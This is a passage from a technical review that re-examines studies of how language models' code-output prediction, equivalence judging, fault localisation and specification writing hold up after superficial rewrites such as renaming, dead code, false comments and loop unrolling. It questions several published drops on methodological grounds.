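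o3-mini provides the clearest comparison of reasoning effort within a single model. On LiveCodeBench, raising the effort from low to high reduced the drop caused by false comments from 12.3 to 5.6 points, but increased the drop caused by false hints from 19.6 to 28.4 points. Lam and colleagues had capped o3-mini's output at 20,000 tokens, and some high-effort answers reached that limit. Cut-off answers can't account for the whole 28.4-point drop, because the answers averaged 3,767 tokens. At most 19% could have reached the limit, even if the rest contained no reasoning.

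More reasoning therefore helped o3-mini when comments only misdescribed the code, but hurt it when they gave false hints about the result. Longer reasoning may give o3-mini more chances to return to a false hint and justify it. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ also reasoned at length but rarely followed the false hints, so long reasoning doesn't always cause this problem. The difference may come from how each model learned to weigh a comment against its own calculation, which can't be determined from its size or reasoning effort.

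## Two 2026 studies that found large drops in frontier models

*CodeCrash* and *TREAT* found that renaming and structural rewrites barely affect the strongest reasoning models, but two studies of newer models found large drops. Spiess and colleagues measured a drop of 23 percentage points for GPT-5.2. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, in a 2026 revision of their paper, report drops of up to 70 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers ran the models and counted the answers. If the results hold up, the best models are still sensitive to superficial changes, perhaps more so than weaker ones.

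### Fourteen models on rewritten CRUXEval programs

Spiess and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models predicted outputs for the CRUXEval programs, for copies with renamed variables, and for copies that mixed structural rewrites with dead code. The structural rewrites swapped operands, swapped branches or exchanged loop types.

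The researchers used CRUXEval's prompt for immediate answers, which shows two solved examples and tells the model not to output extra information. They counted a response with several predictions as correct if at least one of them was correct.

The open models' published scores on the original and renamed programs all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 800. But all 14 scores on the second set match whole numbers out of 712, so the scores being compared probably cover different programs.

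The results for Qwen2.5 14B support the same conclusion. Its accuracy appears to rise from 22.5% to 27.5% on the second set, yet the gain isn't significant under McNemar's test. On 712 matched programs, a net gain of 36 correct answers would not be significant only if at least 338 answers had changed between correct and incorrect. The model had only about 356 correct answers across both versions, so it would have had to solve almost entirely different programs before and after the rewrite. More likely, the 712 originals were easier for it than the full 800. Drops of a few points on this set are therefore uncertain, and the renaming results are a better basis for comparing the smaller models.

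### Before and after distillation

Three of the open models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the study also includes the models they started from. The table below lists each drop in points, with the relative drop in parentheses. Negative values are gains.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop after renaming | Drop on the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 12.3% | 1.1 (9.2%) | 3.0 (24.3%) |
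| R1 1.5B, distilled from it | 40.0% | 4.5 (11.3%) | −0.5 (−1.1%) |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 37.0% | 2.6 (7.1%) | 1.5 (4.0%) |
| R1 7B, distilled from it | 62.6% | 1.1 (1.8%) | 2.4 (3.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 3.3 (8.6%) | 3.3 (8.8%) |
| R1 8B, distilled from it | 66.1% | 4.9 (7.4%) | 4.5 (6.8%) |

Distillation raised accuracy on the original programs by 26 to 28 points in every pair, but it had no consistent effect on sensitivity. For the Llama pair, the drop after renaming grew in points and on the odds scale (from a factor of 1.15 to 1.24) but shrank slightly in relative terms. Sensitivity fell on all three measures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair and rose on all three for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair. Together, the three original models lost 8.0% of their correct answers to renaming, and the distilled ones lost 6.2%.

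This is a much smaller benefit than CodeCrash found when it compared DeepSeek-V3 with the full R1. Small models that imitate R1's reasoning may learn to trace programs better without becoming much less sensitive to names. The prompt could also be responsible, because it discourages extra output and ends with the tag that opens the answer, so a model that continues the text would answer immediately. If the distilled models did little reasoning, this test doesn't measure how much reasoning would have helped them.

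Two Nemotron models, which Nvidia trained specifically to reason about code, lost 10 and 11 points on the second set, more than any other open model. They lost only 2 to 3 points from renaming. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 Instruct models of the same sizes changed far less on the second set, with one gaining 0.4 points and the other losing 3.2. Training a model to reason about code evidently doesn't guarantee that it will handle structural rewrites well.

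(The paper's text disagrees with its table about the Llama pair. It gives original accuracies of 37.2% and 67.8%, which would make R1 8B's drops 1.7 points larger. The text also discusses distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters that appear in none of the tables, so parts of it may describe an earlier set of runs.)

### The three frontier models

Spiess and colleagues also tested whether models could handle new inputs to the unmodified programs. They altered the original inputs to generate ten new ones for each of 684 programs.

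Some of the altered inputs made a program crash, and the researchers collected these separately. GPT-5.2 named the right error for only 15% of them, compared with 49% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72% for GPT-5 Nano. CRUXEval's prompt covers only output values, not errors, so the researchers wrote a new version with instructions to track types and values carefully and to report any error. One of its two examples showed a crash. With the new prompt, scores on the crashing inputs rose to 81% for GPT-5.2, 99% for Gemini and 90% for Nano.

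They then used the new prompt on inputs that don't cause a crash, to check that it did no harm there. This produced an accidental control for the rewriting experiment:

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs and inputs | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Renamed variables | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Structural rewrites and dead code | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
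| New inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Original programs and inputs, new prompt | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| New inputs, new prompt | 76.0% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

The last three rows cover only the 684 programs, but on the original questions the models scored almost the same on that subset as on the full benchmark.

GPT-5.2 lost 23 points when the researchers rewrote the programs, and also when they changed only the prompt. It scored 99% on the original questions with the original prompt and between 75% and 80% in every other condition, so the 99% is the result that most needs explaining.

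### How much the models were reasoning

Spiess and colleagues ran these three models with default settings, because developers often do the same. However, the defaults for reasoning effort differ.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* and its model page, *GPT-5.2*, both list "none" as GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort. GPT-5 Nano belongs to an earlier family whose default is "medium", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* states that OpenAI models older than GPT-5.1 don't support "none". For Gemini 3 Pro, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists "high" as the default and "low" as the only alternative.

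The higher a model's default effort, the smaller its drop. Gemini 3 Pro, with the highest default effort, lost the least, GPT-5 Nano lost more, and GPT-5.2 lost the most. Three models from two companies can't establish a trend, but this pattern explains how GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, could outperform GPT-5.2, a newer flagship from the same company.

The prompt probably made the difference larger. When reasoning effort is "none", OpenAI advises developers to encourage the model to think or outline its steps before answering, but CRUXEval's prompt tells it to give only the answer. GPT-5.2 therefore probably had to answer without writing out its reasoning first. The older GPT-4 reached 63%, so a score between 75% and 80% would be unsurprising under those conditions.

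GPT-5.2's result is therefore weak evidence about whether a frontier model that reasons is sensitive to rewrites. The setup used in the test is also becoming less common. OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models recommends the "none" setting for uses such as voice and fast information retrieval, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do not support it.

### Where the 99% could have come from

Missing reasoning explains why GPT-5.2 scored below 80% in most conditions, but not why it reached 99% in one.

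Contamination is an obvious possible explanation. CRUXEval came out in 2024, and OpenAI says GPT-5.2's training data runs to August 2025, so the model could have memorized answers for the original inputs but had to work out those for the new ones. To account for the whole gap between 99.1% on the original inputs and 79.6% on the new ones, it would have to have memorized about 96% of the original answers. That is a large share, but it is possible for a small, public benchmark.

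The results with the new prompt are harder to reconcile with memorization. GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones, so almost none of the supposed advantage remained. The functions and inputs were the same as before, and only the instructions and one of the examples had changed. Memorization would have to account for 96% of the answers with one prompt and less than 1% with the other. Such a large drop would be surprising, even though some recall can depend on exact wording.

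Spiess and colleagues found that in about 4% of the cases GPT-5.2 had previously got right, the new prompt led it to predict an error that didn't occur. This roughly matches the 3.6-point drop that the prompt caused on new inputs, but leaves about 19 of the 23 points lost on the original inputs unexplained. Those 19 points almost exactly match how much better the model did on the original inputs than on the new ones with the old prompt.

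A difference in setup would explain all of this more simply. If GPT-5.2 reasoned during the first run on the original questions but not during the later ones, it would score 99% in that run and below 80% in the others. The drop would then measure the effect of turning off reasoning. The scores of GPT-5.2 and Nano on the original programs don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 800, although their scores on the renamed programs do. This is a small clue that the first run was different. Some of its answers may be missing, or the researchers may have processed it differently. But the researchers report using default settings throughout, and no published record contradicts this, so the explanation remains a guess.

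Two kinds of measurement error are less likely. If the researchers scored every model on the same programs, the drop can't have come from programs that a rewrite didn't fit, because Gemini 3 Pro got 96% of them right. Random failures, such as lost responses, would have affected all programs about equally. If GPT-5.2's errors on the new inputs had been random, it would have got all ten right for about 10% of the programs, but it did so for 56%. Its errors were therefore concentrated in particular programs, as we would expect if some were too hard to trace without reasoning.

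Spiess and colleagues explain Nano's better results differently, suggesting that it is a quantized and perhaps also distilled version of GPT-5. Quantization stores a model's parameters with less numerical precision, and other research suggests that it can make a model less prone to overfitting and less sensitive to small changes in its input. But they are speculating about how OpenAI built Nano, and their explanation doesn't cover why a new prompt erased GPT-5.2's advantage on unmodified programs. The difference in reasoning effort appears in the companies' documentation and also accounts for Gemini's result.

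Running GPT-5.2 on the original and rewritten programs with reasoning set to both "none" and "high" would be an easy way to test this. Until someone does, its 79.6% on the new inputs is a rough baseline for the model without reasoning. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5.2 lost 3.9 points to renaming and 3.2 to the other rewrites, about as much as Llama 3.1 8B. This estimate assumes that the new inputs are about as hard as the original ones, which seems reasonable because no other model's scores on the two differed by more than 3 points.

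### A smaller drop that is harder to dismiss

The results for GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro are better evidence that sensitivity persists in models that reason. On the set with structural rewrites and dead code, Nano lost 9 points and Gemini lost 3.5, and both drops were significant at the 0.1% level. Nano made about 86 errors on the 712 rewritten programs, up from about 22 on the originals, and Gemini made about 30, up from 6.

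Noise between runs is unlikely to have caused the drops, because both models' scores on the original questions barely changed when the researchers used the new prompt. Memorization is also unlikely, since both did equally well on new inputs. The mismatch between 712 and 800 programs can't easily explain the drops either, because these models got so few of the originals wrong.

The rewrites reduced both models' odds of a correct answer by a factor of five or six, compared with about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, though the larger factors depend on very few errors on the original programs. Some of the effect could come from the extra steps that dead code adds. Renaming, which adds no steps, lowered Nano's score by 3.3 points and Gemini's by less than one, and Gemini's drop was not statistically significant.

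These drops are larger than those *CodeCrash* found for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, none of which lost more than 2 points under that study's combined rewrite. *TREAT* found no average drop for GPT-5. The studies used different rewrites and prompts, so their results may not conflict, but they suggest that results for one set of structural rewrites don't necessarily carry over to another.

### Five mutations and five attempts

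Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested nine models on CRUXEval and on the 479 LiveCodeBench samples. They rewrote the programs in five ways, which they call mutations: renaming, mirroring comparisons, swapping branches, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and partially unrolling loops.

Unrolling takes the last one or two passes out of a loop and writes them separately after it. In the running example, the loop would stop before the last number, and a copy of its body would then handle that number:

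```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums) - 1:
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
        i += 1
    if len(nums) > i:
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
    return total
```

For each mutation, the researchers generated up to two rewritten versions of a program, each with a single change. They asked the models to predict the output and explain their reasoning. If a model answered incorrectly, they told it so and let it try again, for up to five attempts within five minutes. Mistral and SemCoder don't support further interaction, so they had only one attempt.

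This feedback makes some questions much easier. One LiveCodeBench function, `isAcronym`, checks whether a string consists of the first letters of a list of words, so it returns only true or false. After feedback that "true" is wrong, a model can answer "false" without understanding the program any better.

### Whether correct answers came from correct reasoning

A correct prediction can also follow from a faulty explanation. To measure how often this happens, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the models' explanations for every correct prediction on the unmodified LiveCodeBench programs. The experts labeled each explanation three times, without knowing which model had written it, and then resolved their disagreements. They counted an explanation as sound if it correctly described how the program turns its input into its output.

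The first column below shows the share of programs that each model predicted correctly. The other columns group those correct predictions by the quality of the reasoning.

| Model | Correct predictions | Flawed reasoning | Sound, first attempt | Sound, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6% | 55.1% | 25.9% | 18.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% | (one attempt) |
| CodeGemma 7B | 33.2% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 3.8% |
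| GraniteCode 8B | 34.9% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0% | 16.1% | 83.9% | (one attempt) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6% | 10.3% | 81.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5% | 3.0% | 95.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% | 91.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Weaker models often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, while the two frontier models almost never did. Higher accuracy didn't always mean sounder reasoning, since Qwen3-Coder solved fewer programs than Qwen2.5-Coder but gave sound explanations for a larger share of its correct answers. Size doesn't explain the whole difference either, because the rate of flawed explanations ranged from 10% to 50% among the 7-billion-parameter models.

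The experts may have been too lenient. One of the paper's examples of sound reasoning comes from GraniteCode, which correctly answered "false" for `isAcronym` on its second attempt. The first letters of the words "an" and "apple" are "aa", but GraniteCode wrote that they were "an". In another example, Llama 3.2 correctly counted 7 whole numbers from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8, but listed only 1 and 2 from the first range, which would make the total 6. If the experts often accepted such explanations, the true rates of flawed reasoning are higher than the table shows, especially for the models that relied most on feedback.

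A model may also not have used its explanation to produce its answer. In one transcript, GPT-5.2 had to find the largest product of any group of numbers from the list −4, −5, −4. It answered 80, then calculated in its explanation that the product of all three is −80. The correct answer is 20, which it gave after feedback. A model that did the calculation first would have been less likely to make this mistake.

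This transcript and GPT-5.2's overall results both fit the idea that the model wasn't reasoning before it answered here either. The table implies that it solved about 89% of the LiveCodeBench programs on the first attempt. In CodeCrash, the much older GPT-4o reached 94% on the same samples when it wrote out its steps first, and o3-mini reached 99% even at low effort.

On CRUXEval, GPT-5.2 solved 86% of the original programs within five attempts, below the 99% that Spiess and colleagues recorded with a single attempt. This is further evidence that the 99% didn't come from memorization, because a model that remembered nearly every answer should have done better with five attempts. But the prompts differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

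### Dividing the scores

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report their largest drops after loop unrolling. On LiveCodeBench, Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 29.6% and GPT-5.2 from 97.1% to 29.0%. The researchers conclude that even the best models are fragile when a program's structure changes.

The pattern in the ratios of each model's score after unrolling to its original score suggests a different cause for the drops. The last column of the table gives the expected score if only 30% of the programs had a loop that the tool could unroll, every other program counted as a failure, and unrolling had no effect on the model.

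| Model | Original | After unrolling | Ratio | Expected with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 32.6% | 10.4% | 32% | 9.8% |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 10.9% | 33% | 10.0% |
| GraniteCode | 34.9% | 8.4% | 24% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 9.4% | 24% | 11.6% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 15.2% | 32% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 15.4% | 30% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 18.4% | 29% | 18.8% |
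| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 29.0% | 30% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 29.6% | 30% | 30.0% |

Every model kept between 24% and 33% of its original score, whether it started at 33% or 100%. It seems unlikely that unrolling a loop would make models as different in ability as Mistral 7B and Gemini 3 both lose about 70% of their correct answers. The similar drops would make more sense if about 70% of the programs had no suitable loop.

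Counting those programs as failures would also explain why the strongest models appear the most fragile, since they have the most correct answers to lose.

The CRUXEval results also fit this explanation. After unrolling, the nine models kept between 25% and 32% of their original scores. Mirrored comparisons are even stronger evidence, because turning `n % 2 == 0` into `0 == n % 2` is a mild change that a capable model should handle easily. After this mutation, models kept between 76% and 102% of their original scores on LiveCodeBench but only 53% to 66% on CRUXEval, where GPT-5.2 fell by 38 points. CRUXEval's functions are much shorter, so probably fewer of them contain a comparison to mirror. The mutation itself doesn't explain why it would do so much more harm on the simpler benchmark.

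This explanation is inferred from the published scores. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska describe choosing applicable statements at random and generating "up to two" versions of each program, so some programs may have no rewritten version. But their paper doesn't say how many programs were rewritten for each mutation, and the 30% figure is also an estimate chosen to fit the scores. If 40% of the programs had a suitable loop, the same results would mean that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 failed on about a quarter of them, which would be a real weakness. A count of the rewritten programs would settle the question. Without one, the drops of up to 70 points can't support the claim that frontier models fail on equivalent code.

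### Gains and losses after renaming

Renaming appeared to help eight of the nine models on both benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 62.6% to 76.6% and SemCoder from 48.0% to 62.4%. It is hard to see why random names such as `eAJMfVcq` would make a program easier to follow.

The way the researchers counted successes probably explains this. They report the share of distinct programs each model solved, so a program apparently counts if the model gets either of its two renamed versions right. That gives a model two chances on each renamed program, with up to five attempts each time, but only one chance on the original. If Qwen2.5-Coder had solved each renamed version independently with a probability of 62.6%, it would have solved at least one of the two for 86% of the programs. Its results on the two versions are surely correlated, so a smaller gain like the observed one is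 plausible even if renaming did some harm.

Almost every program has something to rename, so missing programs would do little to offset this advantage. For the other mutations, missing programs lower the score and second chances raise it, which makes the true effect even harder to recover.

GPT-5.2 scored one point higher on CRUXEval after renaming, whereas Spiess and colleagues found that renaming lowered its score on the same benchmark by 23 points. Second chances and feedback could hide a moderate drop, but probably not one that large. This discrepancy is another reason to doubt their 99% baseline.

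Gemini 3 was the only one of the nine models whose scores fell after renaming, from 100% to 68.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 76.8% to 66.2% on CRUXEval. Missing programs and second chances cannot explain the fall, because the other eight models all gained on the same programs.

The CRUXEval results contain one clue, because the researchers also report how many programs each model solved only after a mutation. From this we can calculate that Gemini solved renamed versions of 67% of the programs it had originally got right and 62% of those it had got wrong. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures are 92% and 25%. If renaming had made the programs harder for Gemini, it should have failed most often on those it had already got wrong. Instead, its success after renaming was almost unrelated to its success before.

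That pattern would make sense if about a third of Gemini's answers were lost for reasons unrelated to the programs, such as failed requests or the five-minute limit. Gemini's low score on the original CRUXEval programs also suggests a technical problem, because Gemini 3 Pro got 99% of them right on the first attempt in the other study. But nothing in the paper confirms that answers were lost, and Gemini's drop after renaming remains unexplained.

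## Tests in which models judge, specify or revise code

Predicting an output means following one run of a program on one input, but many practical tasks require more. If the condition in the running example is changed to `n % 2 == 0 and n > 0`, the program still returns 6 on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, so even a perfect trace of that run would reveal no difference. The outputs differ only when the list contains a negative even number. To judge whether the two programs are equivalent, a model has to think of such a list or reason about the condition in general.

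To find a fault, a model must compare a program with a description of what it should do and name the one wrong line. To write a formal specification, it must state conditions that hold on every input, and to revise code, it must change the right lines without changing the others. Tracing a single run helps less with these tasks than with output prediction, so models may rely more on names, comments and familiar layouts. However, equivalence checking could be easier than output prediction, because a model that sees both versions of a program can check each small edit separately without tracing anything.

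Many of the models in these studies date from before 2025, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so their results provide little evidence about current frontier models.

### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025; published in *Findings of ACL*, July 2026), Oza, Govil and colleagues built the benchmark CETBench from Python solutions to programming-contest problems. Each item is a pair of programs. The two may be identical, different correct solutions to one problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, or solutions to different problems. Pairs of the last type were easy for most of the models. The researchers then applied one to five edits to each pair and asked models whether the programs always produce the same output, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

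The seven kinds of edit include swapping branches, exchanging loop types, renaming variables and reordering statements. Each has one version that preserves the program's behavior and one that breaks it. For instance, the correct branch swap negates the condition and exchanges the branches, while the broken one only negates the condition. Oza and colleagues checked both versions by running the contest problems' tests.

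The table gives accuracy before and after semantics-preserving rewrites. The last column shows how often each model detected that a behavior-breaking edit had made two identical programs different.

| Model | Identical programs | Two correct solutions | Correct and incorrect solution | Breaking edits noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 99.0% → 98.0% | 78.7% → 76.9% | 42.9% → 47.6% | 30.5% |
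| Mistral 7B | 100% → 98.0% | 90.3% → 86.5% | 24.7% → 27.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100% → 99.5% | 99.9% → 99.9% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 97.0% | 73.0% → 71.8% | 66.7% → 72.2% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100% → 98.5% | 71.8% → 70.7% | 86.6% → 89.8% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% → 90.5% | 57.1% → 54.8% | 85.2% → 88.2% | 93.0% |

The breaking edits, which change the correct answer, caused the large drops behind Oza and colleagues' conclusion that simple transformations significantly reduce performance. Semantics-preserving rewrites had a much smaller effect. They made most models slightly more likely to answer "no", which lowered scores by a few points on equivalent pairs and raised them by a few on non-equivalent pairs. If we weight the middle two columns equally, no model lost as much as a point, and GPT-4o gained two.

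Accuracy on equivalent pairs is a poor measure of robustness by itself. DeepSeek-Coder answered "yes" to nearly every pair, so it looks almost perfectly robust to rewrites, but it never detected an edit that changed the program's behavior.

GPT-5.1, the newest model, is the exception to the small drops. It accepted all the identical copies of a program but rejected 19 of 200 rewritten ones. Some of the 19 might contain real differences that the tests missed. But GPT-5 Nano, which was nearly as good at noticing breaking edits, rejected only three, so most of the 19 were probably false alarms. As with GPT-5.2 in output prediction, the cheaper model did better than the flagship. Reasoning effort may again be the cause, especially since the prompt asked for a single word, but this is a guess because the main results don't specify either model's reasoning effort.

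GPT-5.1's low accuracy on pairs of correct solutions may overstate its errors. Contest solutions only have to agree on inputs that the problem allows, and CETBench leaves out the problem descriptions. Two accepted solutions may well behave differently on other inputs, and then "no" would be the right answer to the question as asked.

Asking models to write out their steps had mixed effects. GPT-4o's drop on identical programs shrank from 3 points to 1, but Qwen2.5-Coder's grew from 1 to 13. GPT-4o also became worse at detecting breaking edits, falling from 81% to 65.5%. People who read the models' explanations found many correct "no" answers with a wrong reason. When the two programs used different algorithms and an edit had broken one of them, a model often cited the difference between the algorithms and missed the bug.

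Fine-tuning on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs raised Mistral's detection rate for breaking edits in otherwise identical programs to 77%. It also made the model somewhat more sensitive to harmless differences, increasing the share of harmless copies it rejected from 2% to 12.5%.

Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, used rewrites that take more thought to undo. They complicated programs so that two techniques compilers use to simplify code would restore the original. Copy propagation removes variables that merely duplicate others, and constant folding replaces a calculation with its result when that result never changes. In the running example, a tester could set `one = 1` at the top and replace `n % 2` with `n % (one + one)`.

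In about 41% of cases, seven chatbots failed to recognize that two programs were equivalent. The figure fell to 29% when the prompt mentioned that the programs might differ by copy propagation or constant folding. Average failure rates ranged from 19% for Claude to 55% for Gemini. These are rough estimates, because the dataset has only 33 pairs, made from 11 programs with three equivalent rewrites each.

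When the researchers added versions containing bugs, errors fell to 24% without the hint and 18% with it. Laneve and colleagues take this to mean that finding a mistake is easier than confirming that there is none. A general tendency to answer "not equivalent" would also lower the error rate. *EquiBench* (2025) found such a tendency in models comparing heavily restructured programs written for graphics processors or in x86-64 assembly code. Models seem more likely to judge two programs "not equivalent" when the programs differ more on the surface. Laneve and colleagues' averages don't separate reasoning models from others, so they can't show whether reasoning removes this bias.

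### Stacking rewrites, with and without written steps

Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on that question in *SCRBench*. They applied one to five edits to short Python functions and tested models on 4,500 pairs, half of them equivalent. The semantics-preserving edits rename a variable, insert an unused assignment or a branch that never runs, swap the two sides of a comparison, or turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A non-equivalent pair contains exactly one edit that changes behavior, such as exchanging plus and minus, and any additional edits preserve behavior.

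In a second task, the model saw a non-equivalent pair and had to say which kind of edit had changed the behavior.

| Model | Equivalence, 1 edit | Equivalence, 5 edits | Diagnosis, 1 edit | Diagnosis, 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, no request for steps | 98.3% | 79.3% | 93.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, written steps | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 91.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.2% | 97.1% | 100% | 98.2% |
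| Mistral Small 24B | 98.9% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 60.7% | 70.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 58.0% | 53.7% | 87.8% | 44.2% |

When Qwen3 was not asked to write out its steps, it made almost no mistakes on pairs with one edit but got a fifth of the pairs with five edits wrong. When it was asked to, it made hardly any mistakes on either. Only the prompt changed, so this is strong evidence that writing out steps removes most of the effect of stacking simple rewrites on short functions, but it doesn't show whether reasoning training helps. GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, also did well, but the study did not include a version of it without that training.

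A model can correctly judge that two programs are not equivalent but attribute the difference to a renamed variable. Mistral Small was right about equivalence for 92% of the pairs with five edits, but it identified the harmful edit only about a third of the time.

Larger models generally did better, but the models come from different families, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. GPT-4.1 nano's equivalence scores reflect a bias toward answering "not equivalent", since it got 99% of the non-equivalent pairs right but only 12% of the equivalent ones. Each model answered once per pair at temperature zero, so small differences between the top scores may be noise.

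Saghatchian and colleagues also asked models to list all the edits in a valid order. The best model at this, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 39% of all pairs but only 1% of those with five edits. This is a hard test of attention to detail, but failing it doesn't show that a model is sensitive to superficial changes, because a programmer can be sure that two functions behave the same way without reconstructing the edits between them.

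### Finding the faulty line

*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (Haroon, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten models could no longer locate 78% of the faults they had previously found after the researchers rewrote the surrounding code.

The researchers started with 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each at least 50 lines long and with a description of its purpose. They put one of four faults into each program: a loop that runs one iteration too few or too many, a misplaced `return`, a swapped "and" and "or", or a swapped arithmetic operator. The model received the program and the description and had to give the number of the faulty line. If it succeeded, the researchers applied semantics-preserving mutations and asked again. They added dead code, misleading comments or misleading variable names, sometimes in combination, and in Java they also shuffled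 the order of functions.

In one example, a program places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another, but a loop that checks one of the diagonals stops a row too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the mistake in the unmodified program. After the researchers renamed a function and a variable and added a false comment, it blamed a different line.

It is unclear how much of the 78% is due to the mutations, because the study reports no reruns of the unmutated programs. Averaged across models, faults and languages, the published rates give an initial accuracy of about 26%, which is low enough that noise between runs could account for a large part of the loss.

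The scoring may add to it, because a model has to name the exact line, and inserted comments, inserted code and shuffled functions can all move that line. A model that understands the fault but miscounts the lines in a program of a few hundred gets no credit. The ranking of the mutations fits this explanation. Accuracy was highest after misleading variable names (29%), which move no lines, then after misleading comments (26%), and lowest after dead code (20%). Shuffling Java functions, which adds no text but moves many lines, cut accuracy by 83%. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last, which could also result from losing count. But dead code and shuffling may well distract models for other reasons too. In one case, a model blamed a logging call inside a block that never ran.

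Repeating a mutation gives better evidence of real sensitivity. Haroon and colleagues applied the same kind of mutation between one and eight times. Average accuracy fell from 42.9% to 29.3% in Python and from 15.8% to 8.6% in Java. Noise between runs should be about the same however many times the mutation is applied, so it can't explain a steady decline.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because its four open models, with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, come from different families or had different training. Performance fell most for Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models, and less for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The test also differed between models, because each one wrote its own misleading comments, names and dead code. A stronger model may have written more convincing distractions.

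The results on reasoning are contradictory. Haroon and colleagues classify Claude and Gemini as "reasoning and multimodal" models and credit reasoning for their higher accuracy. But QwQ 32B, also a reasoning model, had one of the largest drops in accuracy, and before any mutation it located only 14% to 17% of the Python faults, depending on the type. The study doesn't test any model with reasoning both on and off.

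It does compare model generations, and found average gains of only 1.0% for Claude and 1.8% for Gemini. Some individual results changed much more. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, initial accuracy on misplaced `return` statements in Java rose from 11% to 42%, while accuracy on swapped operators fell from 69% to 32%. Newer models rarely get that much worse at such a simple task, so the drop may reflect how the models reported line numbers more than how well they understood the code.

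### Writing specifications

A formal specification describes what a program does in a language that a computer can check. For a Java method that starts with `num` and adds 2 to it `t` times, the specification might be that the result equals `num + 2*t`. If the method contains a loop, the author usually must also supply a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass. A verification tool then tries to prove that the program satisfies the specification on every input.

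Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, tested how well models write program specifications, using FormalBench, a set of 700 Java programs. They measured the sensitivity of three 2024 models with 1,794 natural-looking rewrites of these programs. They counted only programs for which a model's original specification had passed verification. Their flip rate, the share of rewrites for which the model then failed to produce a specification that passed, ranged from 27.2% to 39.2%.

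Such figures look large partly because they exclude the roughly 90% of programs on which the models failed from the start. The last two columns give the results as approximate shares of all programs.

| Model | Success on originals | Success on rewrites | Published flip rate | Lost, of all programs | Gained, of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 7.8% | 27.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
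| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 8.3% | 39.2% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 10.9% | 29.2% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The gains can be calculated from the other figures. GPT-4o failed on the rewrites of about 3.5% of the programs after succeeding on the originals, but its success rate fell by only 1 percentage point, so it succeeded on about 2.5% that it had originally failed. By McNemar's test, the net loss would be significant for the other two models but fall just short for GPT-4o. The test overstates the significance of all three losses because it assumes independent results, and many of the rewrites come from the same program.

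Le-Cong and colleagues didn't measure how much answers varied between identical runs in their main experiments, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which could make that variation large. The most common failure was a syntax error in the specification language, which models had seldom seen. A misspelled keyword makes a specification fail verification even if it otherwise describes the program correctly. So the success rates suggest a modest sensitivity in DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the flip rates don't measure how often a rewrite made a model misinterpret the program. Claude may be at the top of the list because its answers are less consistent between runs, not because it is more sensitive to code changes.

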